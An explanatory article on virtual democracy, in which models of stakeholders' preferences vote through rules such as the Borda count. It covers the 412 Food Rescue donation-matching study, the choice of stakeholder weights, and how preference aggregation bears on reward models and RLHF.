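# Combining the Predicted Preferences of Simulated Stakeholders with Voting Rules

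## What virtual democracy is and the voting terms it needs

Virtual democracy is a way of automating decisions. A computer predicts how each person with a stake in the decision would rank the options, then applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings as if they were ballots. The method suits decisions that a group would want to make by vote but that come up too often for people to vote each time.

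A charity that passes on donated food faces one. Whenever a donor offers a load, somebody has to choose among hundreds of food pantries, housing authorities and similar organisations, and the donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and employees may each favour a different one. Kahng, Lee and colleagues, in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, describe a procedure that asks these people for their views once and afterwards relies on models of them:

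1. Collect preferences on example cases. Each voter sees pairs of options and picks the better one of each pair.
2. Learn a model of each voter from those answers.
3. When a real decision comes up, use every model to predict how its voter would rank the options now available.
4. Combine the predicted rankings with a voting rule and act on the result.

Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a Harvard lecture, still teaches the method this way, with prediction and combination folded into one stage.

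The model in step 2 can be simple. If a list of numbers x describes each option (distance from the donor, days since the last donation and so on), the model of a voter is a list of weights β, one for each number, and the voter's score for an option is the weighted sum β·x. People are not perfectly consistent, so a common version adds random noise, in which case the voter picks option x over option z with probability Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 84%, and a lead of two gives about 98%. Learning means finding the weights that make the voter's recorded answers most probable. Because the weights apply to features rather than particular options, the model can also score options the voter never saw.

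A simulated stakeholder is a model that votes in place of a person or a type of person. Its predicted ranking is the order in which it places the options, which may differ from the order the person would give.

### Rankings, profiles and voting rules

A ranking orders the options from best to worst. A preference profile is a list of rankings, one for each voter. A voting rule takes a preference profile and returns one collective ranking, or sometimes only a winner.

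The most common voting rule in virtual democracy is the Borda count. With m options, each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last, and the rule ranks the options by total points. A pairwise-majority rule instead compares options two at a time. Option A beats option B head to head if more than half of the voters rank A above B, and the rule follows these results whenever they form a consistent order.

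The two approaches can disagree with very few voters. Take five voters and three options:

| Place | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second | B | C |
| Third | C | A |

Under the Borda count, A gets 2 points from each of three voters and nothing from the other two, for a total of 6. B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2. So B wins, but a pairwise-majority rule would pick A, which beats both B and C by three votes to two.

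Neither answer is clearly a mistake. Two voters rank A last and none rank B last, which affects the Borda count but not a head-to-head comparison. However, the Borda result depends on C, which has no chance of winning. Without C, the same five voters would give A three points and B two.

Head-to-head majorities may not produce a consistent ranking of the options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters, of whom four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Three well-known rules each elect a different winner. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and recounts,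 elects A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle (here A over B), elects B.

This kind of conflict can't be eliminated entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible profile into a consistent collective ranking that meets two conditions. The ranking must put A above B whenever every voter does, and its order of A and B must depend only on how voters order those two. Any other rule therefore gives something up, usually the second condition, as the Borda count does in the five-voter example. Choosing a rule means judging which failures would do the most harm in its intended use and which are tolerable. Kahng and colleagues add a consideration specific to virtual democracy. Some of the ballots are wrong because they are predictions, and a good rule's results should be mostly unaffected by those errors.

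### Three places where preferences can be combined

A designer can merge many people's preferences into one choice by simulating a vote on each decision, by pooling everyone's answers to train a single model, or by training a model for each person and averaging the models. Pooling and averaging take less computation than simulated voting, and they settle disagreements before anyone has chosen a voting rule.

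**Pooling** is how developers ordinarily train language models on human preferences. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits one reward model, a function that gives every response a score, to all the comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Even when annotators really disagree, the reward model gives each response a single score, so fitting it resolves the disagreement in some way.

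Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem for an idealised case, in which the developer has unlimited comparisons and the model can give any response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate against the other candidates must equal its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the model orders responses by their average win rate, which is the Borda order. In the five-voter example, two voters prefer B to A and all five prefer B to C, so B's average win rate is 70%. The averages for A and C are 60% and 20%. These rates are the Borda totals of 7, 6 and 2 divided by ten. Even if its developer had never heard of Borda, a pooled reward model trained on evenly sampled comparisons from these five people would put B first.

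Real reward models depart from the ideal case because they use one set of parameters to score every response to every prompt. The same survey reports a proof that a simple linear reward model can therefore score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which no standard voting rule would do.

**Averaging.** The designer builds a separate model for each voter, then averages the numbers inside the models to get a single model that decides. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* for dilemmas of self-driving cars, where a system has a split second to decide and cannot consult more than a million individual models. With the weights described above, the averaged model has weights β̄ = (β₁ + … + β_N)/N and picks the option with the highest β̄·x. The choice of voting rule then matters little. Noothigattu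 and colleagues proved that, for a model of this type, the highest-scoring option is at least a joint winner under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking.

The drawback of averaging is that it counts the size of people's weights, while a vote counts only the order of their options. Suppose three voters score A one point above B, and two voters score B two points above A. A vote between the two elects A, but the averaged model favours B, because A's average lead over B is (3 × 1 − 2 × 2)/5 = −0.2 points. In a model with fixed noise, a large weight mainly means that the voter answered the example questions consistently, so it is not a reliable measure of how strongly the voter feels. Someone who cares a great deal but wavers may have less influence than someone who applies a rule of thumb without much interest.

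The designer can keep the individual models separate and hold a simulated vote on each decision. Each model ranks the options, and the designer applies a voting rule to the resulting profile of rankings. This takes more computation, but it is practical when there are few voters and the decision can wait a little, as with food donations. It lets the designer choose the rule and set how much weight each group of stakeholders has, and anyone who doubts a result can check how each group's models ranked the winner.

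Conitzer and colleagues sketch the same approach for a language model in their 2024 paper. For each prompt, the system would generate many candidate responses, along with a sample of descriptions representative of the people it affects. A second model, probably also built on a language model, would predict how each described person would rate each candidate, and the system would return the winning response. They also suggest holding the simulated votes during training and using the winning responses as training examples, so that the finished system wouldn't have to run an election for each prompt. A similar proposal uses personas, which are simulated stakeholders that a designer makes by instructing a language model to answer as a described person or group.

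A system can also combine pooling and voting. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses survey data on self-driving cars with only 13 comparisons from each respondent, too few for accurate individual models. Its experiment therefore pools the responses from each country into one model, and the country models vote. Pooling removes disagreements within a country before the vote, so the voting rule only handles disagreements between countries.

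### From moral dilemmas to alignment

Virtual democracy grew out of work between 2017 and 2019 on machines that face moral choices. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) considers self-driving cars and kidney exchanges, in which an algorithm decides which patients receive which donors' kidneys. People disagree about which considerations matter in such cases, and the paper suggests that one way to handle this is to model the moral values of several people and have those models vote on what to do. It also suggests that the result might be morally better than any one person's judgement, because individual mistakes would cancel out. However, voting cancels only mistakes that differ from person to person, so a bias that most voters share will remain however many votes are counted. Later work on predicted votes has the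 same limit.

Noothigattu and colleagues turned the suggestion into a working system the same year. Their reason for using voting was that nobody can write down ethical principles that everyone agrees on, so a designer who needs an answer has to settle for an approximation that society would accept. In parallel work on kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare simplified types of patient. Without holding a vote, they used the pooled answers to learn one set of weights for breaking ties between equally good sets of matches. Kahng and colleagues then returned to using individual models in the decision itself, and called them virtual voters.

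Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, took up the subject because they met the same problem in their own methods. A language model serves many people who want different things from it. Developers can train it on comparisons or on a written list of principles, but people have to make the comparisons or choose the principles, and they will not all agree.

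Conitzer and colleagues make the argument most fully in a 2024 position paper. Researchers in social choice, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have spent decades on the questions that preference training raises: who should give input, in what form, and how to combine it. Developers who ignore that work will still answer these questions, but by accident, and they risk building systems that represent people badly or push whole groups aside. Conitzer and colleagues expect a more deliberate approach to be fairer, because it includes more people, and more accurate on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something important. They also expect people to accept the resulting system more readily. The paper reports no experiment, so the prediction about acceptance in particular is a conjecture. The basic point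 holds without that prediction: if any system trained on many people's judgements must combine them, developers can only choose whether to do so knowingly. The Borda result for pooled reward models is a very clear example of combining judgements unknowingly.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument beyond preference training. Decisions about whether to build a system, what data to collect and what to optimise also affect people with conflicting preferences, and developers usually combine those preferences implicitly or not at all.

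Baum and Slavkovik (2025) disagree most sharply, criticizing the 2024 paper by name in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that voting only appears to avoid moral theory by having the machine do what people collectively want. Someone must first make moral decisions about who has standing, how to measure their preferences and which procedure to use, and these decisions are often less visible than the moral questions they replace.

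This seems right, and it rules out presenting a simulated vote as morally neutral. It is a weaker argument for avoiding explicit voting rules, because pooling and averaging involve the same decisions and make them harder to find. Anyone who dislikes B's victory in the five-voter example can check the addition and argue for another rule, while a user of a pooled reward model would first have to discover that different people's preferences had been combined.

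## A complete case: matching food donations at 412 Food Rescue

The best documented application of virtual democracy is at 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that moves surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organisations that serve people in need. A donor calls, a staff dispatcher finds an organisation to take the food, and a volunteer who sees the job on the charity's app delivers it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity on a virtual democracy to help dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation.

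The charity wanted an algorithm because dispatchers had too many donations to place, more than 100 each on a busy day, and because 20% of recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. This imbalance arose unintentionally, as dispatchers in a hurry did what was convenient and tended to remember the organisations they had used recently.

Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending each donation to the nearest recipient keeps drives short but favours recipients in those areas. Sending it where need is greatest may mean longer drives, which make volunteers harder to find. The staff were unsure how to balance the two, so they were open to asking everyone else. If the only goal had been to save volunteers' time, a designer could have written the rule without consulting anybody.

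### The participants and the factors

Lee and colleagues started with 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who took part together and shared a model counted as one volunteer. The three staff were the only people who oversaw matching. The others answered an email to the charity's contact list, and the researchers paid them $10 an hour.

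The researchers had already interviewed the charity's stakeholders about what a fair allocation would be. From those interviews they took the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data:

- the travel time between donor and recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves each month
- the poverty rate, median household income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
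- the number of weeks since the recipient's last donation, and its total for the past three months
- whether the food is a common type (bread or produce) or a less common one, such as meat or dairy.

They left out the recipient's address and type, because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age and prompt biased answers. Such choices limited every later stage, because a participant who cared about a factor missing from the list had no way to get it into their model.

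### Two models of each person

In the first session, each participant spent an hour answering 40 to 50 randomly generated questions. Each question described two potential recipients by the factors above and asked which should get the donation. For example, one recipient might be ten minutes away and have received food last week, while the other might be half an hour away, in a poorer neighbourhood, and have received nothing for three months. Participants explained their thinking aloud as they chose.

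The researchers fitted these answers with the noisy linear model from the previous section, which statisticians call the Thurstone-Mosteller model. In this model, a person's impression of each recipient's merit varies along a normal curve centred on β·x. In his lecture on the case, Procaccia sets the variance of each impression at ½ so that the difference between two independent impressions has a variance of 1, which gives the formula Φ(β·(x − z)).

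Lee and colleagues interpret the score as the voter's opinion of how much good a donation would do for society, not as the voter's own gain. So the model of a pantry director is supposed to represent the director's view of where food should go in general, which could well be somewhere other than the director's pantry.

They also tried neural networks, decision trees and models with squared and higher-order terms. The linear model best predicted the answers held back from training, even though it couldn't represent some preferences. Several participants, for example, preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, but a single weight on size can only favour either larger or smaller organisations. Adding squared terms captured that preference but lowered overall accuracy, most likely because there were too few answers to estimate the extra weights.

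In the second session, participants instead wrote their own scoring rules by deciding how many points each level of each factor should earn. They then tried their rules on three to five comparisons and adjusted them. Afterwards, 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models.

In the third session, all participants answered the same 50 new comparisons, and the researchers checked how often each model predicted the answer correctly. The results below cover 14 people, listed in the same order in both columns.

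| Group | Learned model, % correct | Participant's own rule, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 92, 92 | 68, 86 |
| Recipients | 90, 90, 78, 94, 74 | 80, 76, 70, 92, 74 |
| Volunteers | 90, 92, 78, 56, 68 | 76, 82, 82, 80, 88 |
| Donors | 86, 78 | 68, 68 |

The learned models averaged 83% accuracy and the written rules 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people and tied for one. The three exceptions were all volunteers, including one whose learned model got 56%, barely better than chance. Lee and colleagues noticed that accuracy was low when participants said they were applying their rules inconsistently, so some of the error may come from the people rather than the models.

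The two methods weren't compared on equal terms. Many participants had retrained the learned model after writing their rule, so the model reflected their more recent views. The sample is also very small, and Lee and colleagues make no general claim about which method is more accurate.

Participants then chose the model that would represent them. A researcher showed them graphs of both under neutral names and went through every test case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 people who reached this stage chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. (The fifteenth, a member of staff, chose a learned model but didn't complete the test questions.)

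One recipient representative chose his written rule, which was right 76% of the time, over his learned model, which was right 90% of the time. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. He also didn't trust his own answers to the comparisons, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would reproduce any mistakes in them.

A staff member had a related problem. Her written rule favoured factors such as income and poverty, but her learned model gave more weight to travel time because the comparisons reminded her of real organisations and daily logistics. She chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. If the researchers had only asked her to write a rule, her simulated voter would have been noticeably different. This makes it harder to claim that a simulated stakeholder captures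 what someone prefers. The test questions can't settle which model captures her preferences better, because they have the same format as the training questions and so favour the way people think when answering in that format.

Even the better models would make many mistakes in a full ranking. The charity had 380 eligible recipients, which makes 72,010 pairs. If a model got 83% of those pairs right, about 12,000 would still be in the wrong order.

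### From 23 models to one recommendation

For each donation, the system uses the Borda count to combine the models' rankings of the available recipients. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple and because some of them had proved that it tolerates prediction errors well.

The researchers weighted the models' votes by stakeholder group. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, so the researchers asked each participant to divide the voting power among the groups. They averaged the answers to get the group weights, which are each group's share of the total vote. They then gave each group that many votes out of 100 and split the votes evenly among its members, as if each person's ballot had been copied several times.

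| Group | Group weight | Models | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipients | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave staff the most weight, because staff run the operation and know the whole system. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last, because donors aren't involved once the food leaves. Participants rated recipients and volunteers about equally.

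One employee therefore counted for about as much as five recipient representatives or eight donors. The staff's combined 46% of the vote was just short of a majority. If everyone ranked two recipients next to each other and each group voted as a bloc, the staff would win unless all three other groups opposed them, since even the donors' 11% would bring their total to 57%.

Eight of the 23 models belonged to people who had dropped out before the third session, usually because their jobs or schedules had changed. These people never compared their learned model with a rule of their own or approved it as their representative. Four were donors, three came from recipient organisations and one was a volunteer. With the weights above, their models held about a fifth of the total vote. The models' average accuracy on held-back answers was 82%, so there is no sign that they were unusually inaccurate,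 but the system had less authority to use them than the other models.

The dispatcher kept the final say. The system took about five seconds to produce a list of the top twelve recipients, and for each one the screen showed:

- the factors on which it was in the top 10% of all recipients
- its Borda score, next to the score it would have had if every model had put it first
- its average rank within each stakeholder group.

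Almost all participants liked having a person in charge. A dispatcher may know things that aren't in the data, like which organisation will bake pies if it gets peaches. A few participants thought the list was useful for keeping the dispatcher from playing favourites.

Seven participants asked for the screen to show each group's first choice as well, because the top twelve often included none of those first choices. That can happen under Borda, which rewards options that many voters rank fairly high. A dispatcher with only the list would see the compromises but not what each group had given up to reach them.

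### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018, and compared the results with the dispatchers' actual decisions. They filtered out recipients that didn't take the type of food on offer or weren't open for at least two hours before 6 p.m.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Simulated vote |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
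| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfect equality, 100 means one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the clients' neighbourhood | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

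All of these comparisons favour the simulated vote, and Lee and colleagues' statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the differences in the number of donations, poverty, income and distance. The simulated vote spread the food much more evenly than the dispatchers, who sent nothing to 103 of the 380 recipients in those five months. The shift towards poorer neighbourhoods was modest, at about three percentage points of poverty and $2,000 of income.

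An even spread is easy to achieve on its own, since choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, lower than the simulated vote's 42. But random choice couldn't favour recipients in greater need. The vote did, while also shortening the typical drive, and these two results together are the best evidence that it reflected what participants had asked for.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dispatchers, because a simulated recipient always accepts a donation if it is open and takes that type of food. *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes dispatchers phoning one organisation after another until one accepts. Some of the long drives in the historical record may have happened because a closer organisation had turned the food down, and some recipients may have received little because they rarely answered the phone.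 A live system would face the same refusals.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from voting. The staff models gave heavy weight to travel time and the time since a recipient's last donation. Any system that applied those two preferences consistently would tend to shorten drives and distribute food more widely. The same staff, working from memory on a busy day, had done the opposite. Lee and colleagues compared the vote only with past decisions and random choice. They didn't test the three staff models alone, an averaged model or a simple formula, so the improvement may have come more from consistency than from including the other 20 voters.

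### What participants thought of it

The researchers introduced Borda at a workshop with five participants and in later interviews. They described it as adding up points and avoided the words "democratic" and "equal" so they wouldn't influence anyone. Five participants liked that every recipient got a score. One staff member felt this captured the subtleties of her thinking better than counting only first choices. Four said the method reflected democratic values. Three had trouble thinking of any alternative, and one of them said he was fine with Borda for that reason. This is evidence that people find Borda acceptable once someone explains it, but not that they would choose it over another rule, since the researchers didn't show them one.

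Every participant said that the charity's effort to be fair and to include several groups had improved their trust in the algorithm and in the charity. Eight gained a more positive or sympathetic view of the organisation, in some cases because they had learned how hard the decisions were. Seeing other people's models also reassured eight participants that others shared their basic principles. All the group averages favoured poorer neighbourhoods and ranked distance among the top three factors. The groups disagreed mainly about how to balance the factors. Staff put far more weight on travel time and the last donation, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally.

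One volunteer, by contrast, trusted the charity less after seeing that staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because people had built it together. But she had worked hard on her own model and couldn't tell whether others had taken the same care. Voting doesn't address that worry, because a careless model counts as much as a careful one in the same group.

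The staff also learned from their own models that some of them favoured mid-sized recipients and others large ones, which they hadn't realised. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and she wondered whether she had been hearing only from people who complained. These discoveries didn't depend on the vote, so an organisation could build the models for this benefit and then decide in some other way.

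The findings about fairness need more caution than those about usability. They come from interviews that the system's builders held with people who had spent several hours helping to build it. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. The study had no comparison group and no evidence on whether volunteers or pantries that took no part would think the system fair.

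### Who was missing

All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. Of the 16 who answered a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, and the average household income was $65,700. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of diversity to relying on volunteers, and say it reflects the people who volunteer and work for non-profits in Pittsburgh. They planned to recruit from minority groups next.

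The people who eat the food had no vote, so staff at recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues give two reasons: clients generally don't know how the food reaches their pantry, so they would struggle to judge the effects on everyone else, and the charity had no contact details for them. The lack of contact details was a real obstacle, but the first reason is weaker than it looks, because donors also knew little about what happened after a pickup and still got 11% of the vote. Clients also don't need to understand dispatching to have a view on whether food should go to the poorest neighbourhoods first.

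Lee and colleagues also considered whether people might give false answers to benefit themselves. They think this is virtually impossible because each person's model takes part in many unpredictable decisions. Their argument is convincing for a single donation, but less so over a year. A large pantry stays large, so its representative could gain a little in every vote by overstating how much size should matter. With three votes out of 100, the gain would be small, and nobody has tested whether people would try.

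The case is also limited because the groups broadly agreed on principles. When most voters want roughly the same thing, almost any reasonable rule will produce a result they can accept. Lee and colleagues say they don't know how the approach would work with polarised groups, where a vote might be the only way to reach a decision or might fail unless people talk to each other first.

### What became of the system

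The researchers had built their tool into the charity's existing software and said their next step would be to deploy it. There appears to be no published account of a deployment. Researchers were still using the study's data in 2026, but the documents on the charity's later operations describe other tools.

Shi and colleagues, one of whom worked at 412 Food Rescue, wrote in 2020 that dispatchers relied on experience, not a fixed rule, to choose whom to call. They cited the earlier project as a study of how people perceive fairness. The charity has since adopted other research software, and that use is documented. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language-model tool that has sorted volunteers' feedback there since May 2025. The voting system may have handled live donations, but if so, nobody seems to have reported the results.

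One of its designers later helped to automate food matching elsewhere without a vote. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a platform, in use since April 2024, that sends rejected truckloads of food to food banks in Indiana. It compares the food bank nearest the truck's starting point with the one nearest its destination and picks whichever has received less food per person served. The paper proves that no driver has to travel more than three times the shortest route through a food bank, and in simulations for Indiana the average detour was 12%. The rule is easier to explain than 23 weighted models and comes with guarantees. However, its designers decided what fairness meant, and a food bank that disagreed would have no model to represent its view.

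Dispatchers in Pittsburgh now have a tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*, and another researcher. The software removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, favoring those that are close to the donor or haven't had a donation for a while. The dispatcher then chooses the recipient, as in the original design. Food Rescue Hero's description doesn't mention voting or models of stakeholders.

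Food Rescue Hero (2024) reported that more food was reaching organisations that used to receive little. Ridge, who works for the platform, writes in *People Over Algorithms* that the number of donations to sites in the lowest quarter has doubled since the launch, but she gives no comparison group. Some increase would be likely anyway, because a site in the bottom quarter in one period will often receive more in the next.

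Two factors move a recipient up the new list, distance and time since the last donation, and they are similar to the ones that staff weighted most heavily in 2019. The ranking doesn't use poverty or food access, which the other groups weighted about as heavily as any other factor. Food Rescue Hero says that data on food insecurity are too patchy across the areas it serves to use now, but that it would like to add them later.

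## Deciding who is represented and with what weight

At 412 Food Rescue, staff held 46% of the vote and the people who eat the food held none. These shares resulted from the designers' and participants' earlier decisions about which groups to include, who would represent each and how to divide the votes, not from the voting rule. Anyone who builds a simulated vote has to make these decisions before the models rank any options.

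### Groups and the people who speak for them

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) applies to AI two well-known principles from political philosophy about who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes only those who are subject to it. For food donations, the all-affected principle clearly includes the pantries' clients, but the all-subjected principle could include only the staff, volunteers and organisations that have to act on each match.

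Neither principle produces a clear list of stakeholders. Food that goes to one neighbourhood doesn't go to another, so the all-affected principle might include every hungry household in Pittsburgh, even those that no pantry serves. Children and future generations might also count under it, and somebody would need to answer on their behalf.

The boundaries between groups also matter, especially if every group gets the same weight. Suppose the charity had given each of its four groups 25% of the vote. Splitting the recipient organisations into food pantries and housing authorities would create five groups with 20% each, raising the recipients' combined share from 25% to 40% even though nobody had joined or left. Baum compares this kind of choice to drawing electoral districts, which politicians have often done to their own advantage.

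Someone then has to supply each group's preferences. Volunteers are easy to find but may differ from people who don't volunteer. A pantry director can speak for clients but is also responsible for running the pantry, which may conflict with what clients want. Choosing people by lottery avoids both problems but requires a list to draw from, and the charity had no list of its clients.

### Dividing the vote

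There are four common ways to set the weights:

- By person: every simulated stakeholder has one vote, so a group's power depends on how many of its members took part.
- By group: every group has the same total, however large it is.
- By population share: a group's total matches its share of the people concerned, even if only two of its members took part.
- By stake: people get more weight if they have more to lose, carry more responsibility or care more.

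Weighting groups by their share of the population is closest to an ordinary election. At the charity, it would have given the staff almost no weight, because clients far outnumber them. Weighting by stake avoids that, but stakes are hard to measure. Markets measure them roughly, by letting people spend more on what matters to them, but Baum points out that the rich can spend a lot on something they barely care about. The charity's participants chose their weights mostly by role, which is a form of weighting by stake.

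The Borda count can use any of these schemes. The designer multiplies each voter's points by the voter's weight before adding them up. With k options, option x scores

B(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · (k − rankⱼ(x)),

where rankⱼ(x) is the place of x in voter j's ranking and wⱼ is voter j's weight.

The charity's weights give staff 46 votes, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. In this example, a load of food could go to one of three recipients, A, B or C. The staff models rank them A, C, B, and the models in the other three groups rank them B, A, C. A gets two points from each of the 46 staff votes and one from each of the other 54, for a total of 146. B gets nothing from the staff and two points from each of the other votes, for a total of 108. C gets one point from each staff vote, for a total of 46. The table compares this result with two other ways of dividing 100 votes between the same two rankings.

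| Weighting | Staff share | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's weights | 46% | 146 | 108 | 46 | A |
| Equal group weights | 25% | 125 | 150 | 25 | B |
| One vote for each of the 23 models | 13% | 113 | 174 | 13 | B |

With the charity's weights, B lost even though groups holding 54% of the vote put it first. The staff put C between A and B, so each staff vote gives A a two-point lead over B, while each of the other votes gives B a one-point lead. With these rankings, A wins if the staff hold more than a third of the vote.

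The effect can be much bigger on a long list. If donors placed A nine places above B and everyone else placed B one place above A, the donors' 11% would put A ahead by 99 points to 89. So keeping a group below 50% doesn't stop it from overruling all the others.

The result can still be reasonable, since the staff rank B last, perhaps because they know its loading dock is broken, and the others rank A second. But participants who set the staff's weight at 46% might well have thought they were denying the staff a majority, and they would be surprised to see A win. A designer should run proposed weights on past decisions and show people some of the results before asking them to agree. If the concern is that one group keeps losing, proportional rules, covered later, address it more directly than adjusting the weights does.

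*Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) uses the same formula with stakeholders simulated by language models. It generates several plans for a problem such as where to build infrastructure, has the simulated stakeholders rank them, and combines the rankings with weights that add up to 1. It then copies and adapts the plans that do well and repeats the process. Before choosing which plans to copy, it marks down any that exceed a target length. This gives brevity some weight even if no stakeholder asked for it, and a shorter plan can be chosen over the one that won the vote.

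In a test on 30 invented scenarios, a language-model judge gave Lark's plans an average of 29.4 out of 50, against 28.8 for the strongest ordinary model. Replacing weighted Borda with simple averaging lowered Lark's score by 2.4 points. The judge scored qualities such as completeness, feasibility and clarity, so the test provides some evidence that voting improves plans, but none on whether the weights were fair.

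Tanugula and colleagues also describe weighted Borda as robust to strategic manipulation, which is not true in general. In the example above, the three groups that want B could all falsely rank A last. A would fall to 92 points and C would rise to 100, so B would win with 108. A simulated stakeholder has no reason of its own to do this, but a person could give false answers while training it.

### Drawing a representative panel from a skewed pool

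People who sign up to rate language models rarely match the population that will use the models. Many organisers of citizens' assemblies address a similar problem with sortition, a lottery with quotas. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in a method called DemPO.

They started with 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset in which people talk to language models, score the replies and give details about themselves. Their target population was American adults. They built the panel as follows:

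1. Set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with each group's share allowed to miss its target by a tenth of its value.
2. Consider all the panels that meet every quota. The largest possible size was 145 people.
3. Find the lottery over these panels that gives the rater with the lowest chance of selection as high a chance as possible, then raise the second-lowest chance, and so on.
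4. Draw one panel.

Sana and colleagues then trained a model, which they call the Hard Panel, on the panel's comparisons alone. A second version, the Soft Panel, keeps all 1,394 raters and weights each by their chance of selection. It minimises Σᵢ πᵢLᵢ / 145, where πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that rater's choices. They prove that this equals the Hard Panel's error averaged over every panel the lottery might draw. Because each rater's errors are averaged first, raters who made many comparisons don't count for more.

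For comparison, they trained one model on the full pool without weights and another on the 230 raters whom PRISM lists as a representative US sample. They tested all four, along with the original model, on 3,000 questions based on 75 principles. A broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on these principles in an earlier project. A language-model judge ranked the five answers to each question five times.

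Sana and colleagues combined the judge's rankings using six methods, including Borda and a pairwise-majority rule. Every method ranked the Hard Panel first, followed by the US sample, the Soft Panel, the full pool and the original model.

This agreement means only that the overall ranking of the models doesn't depend on how one combines the judge's rankings. The experiment didn't test whether the choice of panel matters more than the choice of voting rule, because the six methods combined the judge's rankings of finished models and never the raters' own preferences. Those preferences went into each model through the same kind of pooled training.

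The consistent order is also weaker evidence for representative panels than it appears. In head-to-head comparisons, the Hard Panel beat the full pool 61.8% of the time, but the Soft Panel did so only 52.0% of the time. Since the Soft Panel has the same objective as an average Hard Panel, demographic balance can't easily explain the difference. The particular 145 people drawn may have been a lucky choice, or repeating a much smaller set of comparisons may have changed the training. Sana and colleagues partly tested the second explanation by shortening the training on the smaller sets, and the order stayed the same with slightly smaller gaps.

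The Soft Panel is the better guide to what demographic weighting does, because it uses the same comparisons as the full pool. But switching from the full pool to the panel changes both the demographic mix and how much each rater counts, because the full-pool model doesn't give raters equal weight. The panel also matches the US only partly. Its members fit the American quotas for age, religion and other traits, but only 56 of the 145 were in the United States.

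Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied both who rated the responses and how the raters' disagreements were handled. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on ratings from liberal, white or female raters did 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black or male raters. Keeping all the conflicting ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than replacing them with the majority's view.

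Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had the stronger effect. But the figures are hard to compare because some are in percentage points and others are relative changes, and lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean better representation. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the method of combination stops mattering once the panel is balanced.

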